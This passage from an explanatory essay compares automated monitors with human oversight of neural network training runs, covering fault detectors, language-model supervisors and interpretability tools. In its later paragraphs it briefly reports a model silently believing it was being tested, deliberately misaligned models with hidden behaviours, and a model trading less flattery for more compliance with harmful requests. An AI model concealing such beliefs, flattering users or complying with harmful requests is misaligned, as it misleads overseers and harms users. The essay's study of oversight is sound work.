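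*AUTOTRAINER* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that detects and repairs five training problems: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dying ReLUs, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. When a measurement crosses the threshold for one of them, the program tries stored remedies, such as gradient clipping for exploding gradients, until the symptom goes away. It could handle many of the faults in this field's case studies. But the threshold matters a great deal, because a rule that reacts when half of a layer's units are dead would ignore three dead filters out of sixteen. The symptom can also disappear while its cause remains.

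Language models can supervise runs more flexibly, as in the o4-mini case and the harder tests by Rao and Advani, where the same instructions led to opposite corrections for opposite faults. Zhang, Lu and Deng caution that AI agents may have seen too few examples of such interventions to intervene reliably. They suggest giving agents better "health indicators", such as how much a unit's activation varies across training examples. Even a simple rule could find a dead filter, because its activation does not vary.

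### Which faults need a person?

Software clearly reacts faster than a person. The autoencoder in DGMTracker failed 13 updates after its first spike. At ten seconds per update, that is just over two minutes, whereas 4,320 updates pass between checks if someone looks at a run twice a day. Reacting quickly can also do damage. Rao and Advani's manager, for example, repeated its corrections too soon when it had no access to its earlier ones. But programmers can fix this by building in a delay, so it doesn't justify having a person watch a dashboard.

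The monitor's more important advantage is probably that it can be tested repeatedly. Nghiem and colleagues could run it on hundreds of checkpoints, try it on other models and find where it fails. Umlaut's user study, by comparison, had 15 participants and six planted bugs. Nobody has a comparable record of how often experts watching a dashboard miss a dangerous run or stop a healthy one, so we can't say whether they would do better than the monitor, which had four misses and five false alarms.

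The best argument for having a person watch is that people can notice faults nobody defined in advance. Rauber and colleagues noticed networks separating light digits from dark ones, which they weren't looking for and no detector had a rule for. Marin's team learned of its contaminated data because a mathematics score seemed too low for that model. Nghiem and colleagues' 68.0% miss rate shows how badly a monitor can do without suitable examples.

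These cases are real successes, but they were selected, and no study counts the faults experts overlooked. The two discoveries also did not require live viewing, so they support having a curious person examine the results, which takes much less effort than watching the run.

Software is also getting better at finding faults that no one has defined in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.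 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Both methods turn a model's internals into something that a person or another program can search, so people may not keep their advantage at finding undefined faults for long.

People still have to decide which outcome they want, however good detection becomes. No measurement can determine whether fewer hallucinations are worth 140 forgotten facts. The measurements themselves also depend on such judgments. In Kaplan's tests, for example, a hedged answer counts as misaligned, which another researcher could reasonably dispute. People can make most of these decisions before a run starts and let software carry them out. They have to decide again when training produces a conflict they hadn't foreseen, such as a model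 that flatters users less but complies with more harmful requests.
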